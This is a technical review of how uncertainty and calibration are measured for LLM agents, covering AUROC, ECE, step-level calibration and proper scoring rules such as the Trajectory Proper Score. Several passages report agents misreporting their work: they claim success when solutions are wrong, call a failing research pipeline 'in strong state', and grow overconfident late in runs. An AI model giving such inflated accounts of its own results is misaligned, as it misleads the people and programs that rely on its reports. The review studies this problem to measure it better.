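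Better agents make this problem worse because they leave fewer failures to rank. At a failure rate of 3.5%, an evaluator would need about 1,000 runs to reduce the standard error to 0.05. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* leaves out the telecom tasks because current agents solve nearly all of them. Successes can also be too rare. In eight of Bouchard and Chauhan's 20 combinations of model and dataset, fewer than 20 runs failed or fewer than 20 succeeded, and they warn readers not to treat the order of estimators there as settled. In the other twelve, the 95% intervals still typically extended 0.10 on either side of the estimate.

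### Do better estimators rank better?

The weak pilot results for stated confidence may partly come from averaging answers about single actions. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that stated confidence at the final step had a mean AUROC of 0.85 across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, counting only runs of at least 11 steps. The final value ranked runs better than the mean or maximum across a run's steps, but it comes too late to prevent most mistakes.

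Bouchard and Chauhan also asked each model about its whole run. They showed it the transcript up to the last action and took the probability it gave to the word "True". AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85 on BFCL-v4, 0.59 to 0.71 on retail tasks, and 0.23 to 0.66 on airline tasks. No estimator did well for every model and domain.

Some estimators tended to rank failures above successes, which gives an AUROC below 0.5. Of the 240 AUROCs that Bouchard and Chauhan obtained from token probabilities, 91 fell below 0.5, and 21 of those had intervals entirely below it. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.205 on airline tasks and 0.301 on retail tasks for the probability of the generated text. The noise was considerable, since a purely random score got 0.441 on the airline tasks. Reversing the scores would correct such a ranking only if the direction were consistent. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom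 tasks, the same token-probability score had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over steps and 0.23 when taken from the first step, so labelled runs were needed to know which way to read it.

When an agent usually fails, agreement between runs can rank failures above successes, because a run that agrees with the others has probably failed too. Bouchard and Chauhan had a second model judge whether three resampled runs reached the same result as the original. This measure had the highest AUROC in several airline and retail cases, up to 0.87, but fell to 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini on telecom tasks. That agent succeeded on only 11% of the tasks, so most of the comparisons were between two failed runs.

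Duan and colleagues tested UProp, their method for inherited uncertainty, with five models on two main benchmarks. In AgentBench-OS, an agent completes tasks on a Linux computer, and in StrategyQA, it answers questions using Wikipedia search. The researchers sampled ten runs per task and ten decisions per step, and gave seven single-step methods the same samples. On the Linux tasks, UProp averaged 0.771 and the best of the seven averaged 0.748. On StrategyQA, UProp averaged 0.628 and the best of the seven averaged 0.593. The reported gains of 2.3% to 11% are percentage-point differences between averages, from UProp's lead over the best other method on the Linux tasks to its lead over the worst on StrategyQA.

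Predictive entropy, the average negative log-probability of sampled decisions, sometimes beat UProp. It scored 0.707 against 0.704 for Qwen2.5-72B on the Linux tasks and 0.623 against 0.604 for GPT-3.5-Turbo on StrategyQA. Duan and colleagues also rejected the least certain answers and measured the success rate among the rest, averaged over all rejection levels. On StrategyQA, UProp scored 76.4 on this measure and the best rival 75.1. The main results have no error bars, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller gaps are real. The experiments do support the idea behind UProp, because removing the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps lowered AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4.4 to 6.7 points for every model.

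### A perfect ranking can have the wrong numbers

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so any increasing transformation leaves it unchanged. An estimator that gives 0.51 to every failed run and 0.52 to every successful one has an AUROC of 1, and so does an estimator that gives 0.01 and 0.99. But a person who sees a single run from the first estimator, with a confidence of 0.52, would think it about as likely to have failed as succeeded, although every run with that score succeeded.

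Real estimators can rank well but give badly wrong values. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on ALFWorld, the household simulation, with 100 tasks for each method. A score based on the product of the step confidences reached an AUROC of 0.96, but it differed from the observed success rate by 0.44 on average.

Defenders of ranking reply that one can fit the scale afterwards. If 62% of labelled runs with an entropy near 0.40 succeeded, an entropy of 0.40 becomes a 0.62 probability of success, and other values can be converted the same way. A fitted curve that always rises or always falls preserves the ranking, except that it reverses the order when higher scores indicate failure. It cannot otherwise improve the ranking, so they think it makes sense to choose the estimator that ranks best first and fit its scale later. Anyone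 who uses token probabilities needs labelled runs anyway, to find out whether higher scores indicate success or failure.

This is a good reply when labelled runs are plentiful and resemble the runs to come. Four failures are too few to fit the low end of a scale. A curve fitted to one agent may also be wrong for another, such as the weaker of Shen and colleagues' two software agents. Even for the same agent, a fitted scale may not hold at every step of a run. The section on the view that every step's probability should be scored describes an experiment that addresses this question.

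### Ranking tasks instead of runs

A fitted scale does not help if the estimator ranks the wrong thing. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example with two bug-fixing tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent tried each task ten times and solved the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Suppose an estimator uses no information from the runs and gives every attempt at the easy task a confidence of 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one 0.1.

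The 20 runs contain ten successes and ten failures, which make 100 pairs:

- In 81 pairs, a success on the easy task meets a failure on the hard one, and the order is right.
- In one pair, the success on the hard task meets the failure on the easy one, and the order is wrong.
- In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task and tie, which counts as nine correct pairs.

AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. But within either task it is 0.5, because the estimator does not distinguish attempts that will fail from those that will succeed.

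For any benchmark, the pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

A_pooled = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross

Here w is the share of pairs in which the same model attempted the same task, A_within is the AUROC on those pairs, and A_cross is the AUROC on all others. In the Django example w is 18%, but it shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. In a collection of 5,000 runs, ten on each of 500 software tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that w was 0.07%. Raising A_within from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect) would by itself add only about 0.0003 to the pooled AUROC.

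They then measured how well task difficulty alone separates failures from successes. On 80,036 software runs by three Llama-3 models, they scored each run by the same model's failure rate on its other attempts at that task. The pooled AUROC was 0.945. The same procedure on τ²-Bench gave 0.75 to 0.90 across 18 combinations of domain, model and configuration, with a median of 0.855. That median is close to the 0.85 in *Last Step Matters*, although the benchmarks differ, so an AUROC of about 0.85 doesn't prove that an estimator uses any information specific to the run.

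A real estimator doesn't have the results of other attempts, and estimating difficulty without them can be hard. A predictor given only the bug report and the name of the software project reached about 0.60 on two of the software collections. On a third collection, which covered ten domains, the domain and the benchmark's own difficulty rating were enough to reach 0.826.

Predictors that used data from the run itself gained little from its early steps. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained classifiers on features such as message lengths, error messages and repeated actions. After five steps of the Llama-3 runs, the pooled AUROC was 0.69 and the within-task value was 0.54. Among the runs still going after 20 steps, the values were 0.75 and 0.65. On 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task value stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through the first 20 steps, while the pooled value was about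 0.67.

An agent's own stated confidence can show the same pattern. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state the probability that its whole run would succeed. The trained agent's estimates at its first step identified which tasks it was likely to fail, but its estimates were much less able to separate good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

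Knowing which tasks are hard is still useful, because the booking company could send difficult requests to its staff before the agent starts. But to decide whether to stop a booking halfway, it needs an estimator that can tell a failing attempt from a successful attempt at the same request. The τ²-Bench pilot, the tests by Bouchard and Chauhan and the UProp experiments cannot show whether any estimator does this, because each scored one run per task and so compared only runs of different tasks.

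### The length of a run as a hidden clue

Length can raise AUROC in a similar way. An ALFWorld run stops when the agent reaches its goal, so successful runs are often short, while failed ones tend to continue to the step limit. Matsnev replaced the confidences with 1 divided by the length of the run. This length score reached an AUROC of 0.98 in the test where the real score had reached 0.96. A warning system could not have used it, because the final length is unknown until the run is over. The effect was weaker on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and the length score was close to chance or below it on simulated copies of real websites.

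Even a step's position in a run can indicate the outcome, because only long runs have late steps. Hathidara compared the trained confidence with a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output.

| Environment | Trained confidence | Step number and output length | Trained confidence after removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
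| WebShop | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

The confidence contained some information that the simpler predictor lacked in all three environments, but the simpler predictor had the higher AUROC in two of them. The strength of such baselines varies. Lin and colleagues found that a baseline using only the position in the run helped on one task but not on another.

Hathidara's remedy is to compare successful and failed attempts at the same task, matched by step number. This removes the effects of task difficulty and step number, but it requires several runs of each task and can use only tasks with both successes and failures. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, 22% to 41% of model-task combinations had both. For their detailed τ²-Bench analysis, they required at least 30 such tasks for each model and configuration, which no group of airline runs had.

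## The view that stated probabilities should match observed frequencies

A booking company can use a ranking to decide which runs to check first, but not to judge how far to trust any one of them. If its agent gives bookings an 80% chance of success, about one in five of them should fail. An estimator is calibrated if it meets this standard for every probability p that it reports, so that P(Y = 1 | F = p) = p, where Y = 1 means the run succeeds and F is the reported probability.

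Programs rely on stated probabilities as much as people do. Suppose a wrong booking costs $300 to undo and a human check costs $100. If an agent gives a booking an 80% chance of being right, the expected loss without a check is 0.2 × $300 = $60, so a program that compares costs will skip the check. If such bookings succeed only half the time, the expected loss is $150, and skipping the check is a mistake that ranking the bookings by confidence would not reveal.

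Calibrated estimates also mean the same thing whichever agent or method produces them, so the company could apply one threshold to all of them. The company can easily check calibration by collecting the runs with an estimate near 80% and checking whether about 80% of them succeeded.

### How often agents succeed, and how often they expect to

Measurements suggest that agents usually miss this standard by overestimating their chances of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compared estimated and actual success rates on coding tasks. GPT-5.2 Codex succeeded 35% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini-3-Pro 22%. All three models overestimated their success, whether the estimate came before the attempt, after it, or from an adversarial review of the finished work. In the paper's opening example, the estimated chance of success for one bug fix rises from 72%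 before any code exists to 78% partway through.

Low success rates make overconfidence more likely, because far more of the possible estimates lie above the actual rate than below it. On these tasks, where the success rate was 22%, an agent that always stated a 50% chance of success would count as overconfident.

Two other papers describe the same tendency. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) gave a coding agent business tasks in a company's planning software. The agent almost always reported success, even when its solution was wrong. According to the paper, this happens because the software returns an error for a malformed request but not for a poor business decision, and because training on code may teach a model to treat a script that runs as a completed task. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents attempted AI research projects. One reported that its pipeline was "in strong state"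 when its average return, the reward it was trying to maximise, was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline. Neither paper compares stated probabilities with success rates, so these cases show unwarranted optimism but not how large a correction the agents would need.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts N runs into bins by confidence, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and finds the gap between mean confidence and success rate in each bin. ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of runs n_m:

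ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × | success rate in bin m − mean confidence in bin m |

Here are 100 invented runs of the booking agent.

| Stated confidence | Runs | Successes | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

ECE depends on the choice of bins, even when the estimator and the runs stay the same. With ten bins of equal width, each row falls in its own bin, and ECE is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.135. With two bins split at 0.5, the last three rows share a bin. Their mean confidence is 0.806 and their success rate is 0.738, because the underconfidence at 0.60 cancels some of the overconfidence at 0.80 and 0.95. ECE falls to 0.095. With a single bin, the mean confidence is 0.725 and the success rate is 0.71, so ECE is only 0.015.

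Narrow bins cause the opposite problem, because chance alone creates gaps when a bin holds few runs. Suppose an estimator gives a probability of 0.5 and is exactly right. In a bin of 100 runs, the success rate will differ from 0.5 by about 0.04 on average, and in a bin of ten runs by about 0.12. ECE adds up the absolute values of these gaps, so they never cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated estimator gets an ECE above zero.

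Some evaluators use bins with equal numbers of runs instead of equal widths, and others subtract an estimate of the error expected by chance. Lin and colleagues note that these choices can change which of two methods has the lower ECE, and they recommend checking results under several of them. ECE also doesn't measure the direction of the error, so an agent that is always 20 points too confident has the same ECE as one that is always 20 points too cautious, though only the first will lead its owner to trust bad runs.

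### Trajectory ECE and the AUQ results

ECE requires one confidence value per run, but an agent's trace contains many. Zhang and colleagues therefore define trajectory ECE, which reduces the trace to its last, mean or minimum confidence and then calculates ECE as above. They used it to test AUQ, their method for storing an agent's uncertainty in memory and making it reconsider uncertain steps. They ran the tests on 140 ALFWorld games and 140 WebShop tasks, with at most 50 steps each.

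| Method | ALFWorld success | ECE, last | ECE, minimum | WebShop success | ECE, last | ECE, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 63.6% | 0.306 | 0.255 | 29.3% | 0.335 | 0.329 |
| Majority vote over six samples | 69.5% | 0.185 | 0.178 | 37.1% | 0.225 | 0.242 |
| Memory only | 65.7% | 0.109 | 0.104 | 31.4% | 0.185 | 0.138 |
| Reconsideration only | 72.9% | 0.205 | 0.131 | 38.6% | 0.209 | 0.262 |
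| Full AUQ | 74.3% | 0.174 | 0.093 | 42.9% | 0.188 | 0.210 |

Every version of AUQ had a lower trajectory ECE than the standard agent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that better calibration leads to better performance, but better performance can also lower ECE. If an estimator is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its success rate, so an agent that succeeds more often will have a lower ECE even if its confidence stays the same. On WebShop, full AUQ raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points and lowered ECE under "last" by 14.7 points, so the higher success rate could account for nearly all of the drop in ECE.

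The memory-only version provides better evidence that the confidences themselves improved, because it raised success by only 2.1 points on each benchmark but lowered ECE under "last" by 15.0 points on WebShop and 19.7 on ALFWorld.

Reconsidering a step can also make confidence less accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that reconsidering often raised stated confidence more in failed runs than in successful ones. In successful runs, confidence usually started above 0.9 and had little room to rise. On hard tasks, the model sometimes produced a plausible but wrong plan, and its confidence rose from about 0.5 to 0.9.

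A sample of 140 runs is small for a measure that uses bins. If the runs fell evenly into ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated estimator could have an expected calibration error (ECE) of up to about 0.10 by chance, which is close to the lowest values in the table. Stated confidences tend to cluster in a few bins, which would reduce this effect, but differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods still mean little.

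A more basic problem is that an accurate trace can have a poor trajectory ECE. Suppose an agent's true chance of success is 0.5 at step 1, and at step 2 it becomes 1 in half of the runs and 0 in the other half. An estimator that reports exactly these values has an ECE of zero under "last". Under "mean", successful runs get 0.75 and failed ones get 0.25, so ECE is 0.25. Under "minimum", successful runs get 0.5 and failed ones get 0, so ECE is again 0.25.

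When an agent can recover from a bad step, its lowest step confidence underestimates its chance of success, even if its confidence at every step is accurate. An overconfident agent may then score well because its overconfidence offsets this underestimate. The score of 0.093 for full AUQ on ALFWorld therefore does not show that its confidence was accurate at any particular step.

### Checking every step against the outcome

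Lin and colleagues avoid aggregators by comparing every forecast in a run with the run's outcome. If the booking run with the trace 0.70, 0.40, 0.80, 0.90 succeeds, it gives four pairs: (0.70, 1), (0.40, 1), (0.80, 1) and (0.90, 1). Their trajectory-checkpoint ECE (TC-ECE) sorts the pairs from all runs into bins and applies the ECE formula to pairs instead of runs. The evaluator must choose the checkpoints by a rule that does not depend on the estimator, such as every step or every fifth step.

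Forecasts made during a run should be calibrated at every step. Among runs that reach step 4 and have a forecast of 0.7 there, about 70% should succeed, and the same should hold at step 1 and step 10. TC-ECE pools the steps, so a good score can hide miscalibration at individual steps, partly because different runs are present at different steps.

Suppose 200 runs start, and 100 of them finish by step 3, all successfully. Of the 100 that continue to step 4, 40 succeed. An estimator assigns every run a 0.6 probability of success at both step 1 and step 4. At step 1, 140 of the 200 runs go on to succeed, so the forecast is 0.10 too low. At step 4, it is 0.20 too high. Pooling the two steps gives 300 forecasts of 0.6, and exactly 60% of them (180) belong to successful runs, so TC-ECE is zero.

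Long runs also carry more weight because they contribute more forecasts. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 31.7% of its ALFWorld runs, but only 11.0% of forecasts came from successful runs, because failed runs usually continued towards the 50-step limit. Lin and colleagues therefore also define a version in which every run counts equally.

### Overconfidence late in a run

Lin and colleagues ran three experiments with four models. One used chains of unrelated questions to test whether multiplying the step confidences gives the right confidence for the whole chain. The other two collected a forecast of the final outcome at every step. In one of these, Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The agent had at most six steps per question, and at each step it could search for an article or give its answer. The runs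 produced 954 forecasts.

The last column of the table shows the gap after the researchers rescaled the forecasts with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as confidence rises.

| Step | Runs | Success rate | Mean forecast | Gap | Gap after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.657 | 0.490 | −0.166 | −0.072 |
| 2 | 299 | 0.659 | 0.634 | −0.025 | −0.027 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.680 | 0.842 | +0.163 | +0.014 |
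| 4 | 55 | 0.345 | 0.624 | +0.278 | +0.263 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.276 | 0.559 | +0.283 | +0.316 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.133 | 0.453 | +0.320 | +0.414 |

The agent was too cautious at first and too confident later. Its confidence fell after step 3, from 0.84 to 0.45, but the success rate of the remaining runs fell further, from 0.68 to 0.13. Most runs had ended by then, and those that ended after exactly three steps had succeeded 77% of the time. Any forecast that ignored which runs were left would become overconfident in this way. The error still matters because a person watching a run at step 5 needs the probability of success for runs that have lasted that long.

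The pooled TC-ECE was 0.125 (95% interval 0.102 to 0.165), which does not show that the error changes direction. Rescaling lowered it to 0.028, a nearly perfect pooled score, but mainly corrected the early steps, which supply most of the forecasts. The gap at step 4 barely changed, and the gaps at steps 5 and 6 grew.

Reporting the ECE of the worst single step doesn't work well as a remedy here, because late steps have few runs and chance inflates their ECE. Lin and colleagues simulated an estimator that was perfectly calibrated at every step, and its worst-step ECE was typically 2.2 times its pooled ECE. The ratio for the agent's real forecasts was similar, at 2.3. Their rule of leaving out steps with fewer than 30 forecasts also removed steps 5 and 6, where the gaps were largest. They recommend reporting the signed gap and the number of runs at each step, because estimating a mean takes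 far fewer runs than estimating a binned ECE.

Late overconfidence appeared in all four combinations of model and task. In the next table, the early steps are steps 1 and 2 for HotpotQA and the first ten steps for ALFWorld. The late steps are step 4 onwards for HotpotQA and the last ten steps for ALFWorld.

| Model and task | Runs | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 300 | 0.657 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
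| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 300 | 0.717 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 512 | 0.514 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 416 | 0.317 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

A gap of 0.832 means that Llama's forecasts near the end averaged at least 83%, while at most 17% of those runs succeeded. On ALFWorld, the gap widened by about 0.53 from early to late for both models, with 95% intervals well above zero. The Gemini figure is much less certain because it uses only 13 late forecasts.

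Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B, but its TC-ECE was twice as high, at 0.248. Its forecasts were too high at every step even though it succeeded 72% of the time. Low success rates therefore cannot fully explain why agents are overconfident.

The same agent can also be too confident about a run and too cautious about its steps. On ALFWorld, both models' confidence in their individual actions was lower than the share of those actions that did not lengthen the remaining plan. This held at all 50 steps, including the late steps, where their forecasts for the whole run were far too high. A correction fitted to one kind of confidence would therefore make the other worse.

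### A forecast from the step number alone

Since success rates change so much during a run, Lin and colleagues asked whether an agent's confidence adds any information about success beyond the step number. As a baseline, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts success from the number of steps taken so far, not the run's final length. They fitted the baseline and the rescaling of the forecasts on some runs and tested both on others.

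The table includes the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

| Task and forecast | TC-ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B: stated | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| Stated, rescaled | 0.028 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
| Step number | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B: stated | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
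| Stated, rescaled | 0.008 | 0.196 | 0.549 |
| Step number | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B: stated | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| Stated, rescaled | below 0.001 | 0.098 | 0.498 |
| Step number | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

On HotpotQA, the agent's stated confidence ranked runs slightly better than the step number did but gave less accurate probabilities. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the analysis's twelve comparisons. Most runs had exactly three steps, so the step number carried little information.

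On ALFWorld, the step number was better on all three measures for both models, and these differences did hold up. The step number is informative there because run length is closely related to success. Runs on the easiest type of task averaged 16 steps and succeeded 97% of the time, while runs on the hardest averaged 46 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time.

Comparing the baseline with unadjusted confidence favours the baseline, because it learned from labelled runs. Rescaling gives the stated confidence the same advantage. On ALFWorld, the rescaled confidence matched the baseline's TC-ECE but had a worse Brier score and a much lower AUROC, because rescaling barely changes the ranking.

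On HotpotQA, however, Gemini's stated confidence ranked runs clearly better than the step number, which had an AUROC of 0.495 because the runs were so short and uniform. Gemini's stated probabilities were still far worse calibrated than the baseline's, with a TC-ECE more than 0.2 higher. Whether stated confidence adds information beyond the step number therefore depends on the agent and the task, and four combinations are too few to predict which agents will benefit.

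The rescaled Llama forecast has the lowest TC-ECE in the table but is almost useless. Llama's original confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed. Isotonic regression cannot reverse the order of forecasts, so its best fit was nearly constant at 0.11, the share of forecasts that came from successful runs. The rescaled forecast's Brier score of 0.098 is the same as that of a constant forecast of 0.11. An evaluator who looked only at calibration would choose the rescaled forecast over every other forecast for that agent.

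### Calibrated but uninformative

Raghu and colleagues use a small example to prove that this can happen with any amount of data. Half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a true success probability of 0.2, and half are easy, with a probability of 0.8. One estimator assigns each task its true probability, while another assigns 0.5 to every task.

Suppose half of an agent's runs succeed. One estimator gives 0.2 to half of the runs, of which 20% succeed, and 0.8 to the rest, of which 80% succeed. A second estimator gives 0.5 to every run. Both have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. A company that could check only half of the runs would find 80% of the failures with the first estimator, by checking every run marked 0.2. With the second, it would have to choose runs at random and would find 50% of the failures on average.

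The Brier score distinguishes the two estimators. When the first estimator gives 0.2, the run fails 80% of the time, for a squared error of 0.04, and succeeds 20% of the time, for a squared error of 0.64. The average is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and by symmetry it is also 0.16 when the estimate is 0.8. The constant estimator is always off by 0.5, so its score is 0.25.

A standard decomposition of the Brier score explains the difference:

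Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between a forecast and the success rate of the runs that receive it. A lower value is better, despite the name, and zero means perfect calibration. Resolution is the average squared distance between those success rates and the base rate, so it measures how far the forecasts separate likely successes from likely failures. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which here is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It depends only on the runs.

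The table adds a third estimator that exaggerates, saying 0.1 for hard tasks and 0.9 for easy ones.

| Forecasts | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.80 |

The exaggerating estimator has the worst ECE of the three, although it separates the tasks perfectly and its probabilities are off by only 0.1. The constant estimator ties for the best ECE.

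In *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey call trajectory ECE "resolution-blind" for this reason. Forecasts that vary can also have this problem. If an estimator replaces every true probability with the average of its bin, so that 0.62 and 0.78 both become 0.70, its ECE stays at zero even though it loses all resolution within the bin.

### Reading calibration beside discrimination

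Defenders of calibration can answer that nobody should read ECE alone, because calibration was never meant to show whether an estimate is informative. A second measure can show this. On AUROC, for example, the constant estimator scores 0.50, against 0.80 for the other estimator. Many evaluations already use more than one measure. Zhang and colleagues report AUROC for every method they test, and Lin and colleagues recommend combining a calibration measure, a ranking measure and a score such as Brier. Raghu and colleagues themselves accept ECE as a diagnostic alongside other measures.

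This addresses the example and also corrects the weakness of ranking, because ECE can distinguish the exaggerating estimator from the accurate one, which AUROC cannot do. But both measures can look good when pooled over a run even if late forecasts are badly wrong, so the evaluator still has to check each step separately.

Two measures can also disagree about which estimator is better. On ALFWorld, under "last", full AUQ had a slightly higher AUROC than its memory-only version (0.968 against 0.963) but a worse trajectory ECE. Neither measure shows how much calibration to give up for a given gain in ranking. The Brier score sets a fixed trade-off by subtracting resolution from reliability. It is also strictly proper, so its expected value is best only when the estimator reports the true probability. When applied to one number per run, however, it doesn't determine what the estimator should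 have reported at the other steps.

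## The view that every step's probability should be scored

Raghu and colleagues argue that an evaluator should check the whole confidence trace by scoring every F_t against the outcome, using a measure that always gives the best expected score for reporting the true success probability q_t.

### Why an honest forecast scores best

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is strictly proper in this sense. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) credits Gneiting and Raftery with the modern theory of proper scores, including Brier's, but a short calculation is enough to show why forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

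Suppose a run will succeed with probability q and the estimator reports p. The Brier score is (1 − p)² if the run succeeds and p² if it fails, so its expected value is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the report. The second is the squared distance between the report and the true probability, which is zero only when p = q.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the estimator gave to what happened. If the estimator gave success a probability of p, the score is ln p after a success and ln(1 − p) after a failure. The score is measured in nats and is never above zero, and higher is better. If the true probability of success is q, the expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q, where the expected score is highest.

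Many reasonable-looking measures are not proper, including the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome. The table shows expected scores under this and other measures for a run with a 70% chance of success.

| Report | Brier (lower is better) | Log (higher is better) | Absolute error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.42 |
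| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.30 |

An estimator tuned to minimize absolute error would learn to report a probability of 1.0 whenever success was more likely than failure, because that report gives the lowest expected error.

### The Trajectory Proper Score

The Trajectory Proper Score (TPS) of Raghu and colleagues applies a strictly proper score S at every step and takes a weighted average:

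TPS = Σ_t w_t · S(F_t, Y)

The evaluator chooses the weights w_t in advance, and they must all be positive and by convention add up to 1. The Brier score is negated so that higher values are better. By default, the weights decrease linearly from the first step to the last, so a four-step run uses 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

The booking run had the trace 0.70, 0.40, 0.80, 0.90. If it succeeds, the log scores of the four steps are −0.36, −0.92, −0.22 and −0.11, and TPS is −0.47. If it fails, TPS is −1.19. In the successful run, the 0.40 after the flight search lowers TPS the most, although 0.40 may have been exactly right at that point. One run is therefore weak evidence about an estimator, and honest probabilities score best only on average over many runs.

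A trace gets the best expected TPS only by reporting the true probability of success at every step. If a run succeeds with probability q_t after a given prefix, a strictly proper score has its best expected value when the report F_t equals q_t, and any other report has a worse expected score. TPS adds up these shortfalls with positive weights. Since none of them can be negative, the total is zero only if F_t = q_t at every step. The steps don't have to be independent, as they would for a product of step confidences, because the proof adds expected values and never multiplies probabilities.

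With the Brier score, an estimator's expected loss is

Σ_t w_t · (F_t − q_t)² + a term that is the same for every estimator

So an evaluator can find out which of two estimators is closer to q_t on average by scoring both on the same runs, without measuring q_t.

The agent may lack information that q_t depends on, such as the hidden instructions of a τ²-Bench customer. Its best estimate is then the average of q_t over all the situations that look the same to it, and reporting that average also gives it the best expected score. An estimator can therefore fall short because it lacks information or because it misreports what it has. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast events, calls these an information gap and a reporting gap. Either gap can cause a low score, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which one did.

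### An average over decision thresholds

Proper scores also have a practical interpretation. Suppose a program lets a booking through when its forecast exceeds a threshold c and otherwise sends it to a person. Letting through a booking that fails costs c, and stopping one that would have succeeded costs 1 − c. The two options are then equally good when the chance of success is exactly c, so c is the right threshold for anyone whose costs are in that ratio. For the company with $300 errors and $100 checks, letting a failure through wastes $200 and a needless check wastes $100, so c is 2/3.

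Averaging the cost over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives half the Brier penalty. If the forecast was p and the run succeeds, the program was wrong at every threshold above p, and the average cost is (1 − p)²/2. If the run fails, the program was wrong at every threshold below p, and the average cost is p²/2. The Brier score therefore measures how well a forecast would serve a population of users whose thresholds are spread evenly. The log score comes from the same calculation with each threshold c weighted by 1/(c(1 − c)), which makes a threshold of 0.99 count about 25 times as much as one of 0.5.

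A score is strictly proper as long as every range of thresholds gets some weight. If the thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8 had none, an estimator could report 0.6 instead of 0.8 without worsening its score.

Evaluators can give more weight to the mistakes they care about, and Raghu and colleagues offer a family of scores for this purpose, which weight each threshold c by c^(α−1)(1 − c)^(β−1). An evaluator worried about overconfidence in runs that fail should choose α above β. Raghu and colleagues recommend the reverse, as in their Beta(2,4) score, but their formulas imply that this emphasises underconfidence in runs that succeed. Under Beta(2,4), the penalty is 1/60 for reporting 1 before a failure and 1/30 for reporting 0 before a success, because most of the weight lies on low thresholds, which suit users for whom failures do little harm.

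### Scoring one number per run

Zhang and colleagues also use a Brier score, but they apply it to the last, mean or minimum value of each trace. The score is strictly proper for that one number but not for the whole trace, and an honest trace can score worse than a dishonest one.

Raghu and colleagues show this with a two-step run. The chance of success is 0.5 at step 1, then becomes 0.7 or 0.3 with equal probability at step 2. If an estimator reports these values honestly, their mean is 0.6 or 0.4. The best single forecast at the end of the run is 0.7 or 0.3, so the honest mean is always off by 0.1, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected squared error. The estimator can avoid this penalty by exaggerating at step 2. If it reports 0.9 instead of 0.7, and 0.1 instead of 0.3, the mean is exactly 0.7 or 0.3.

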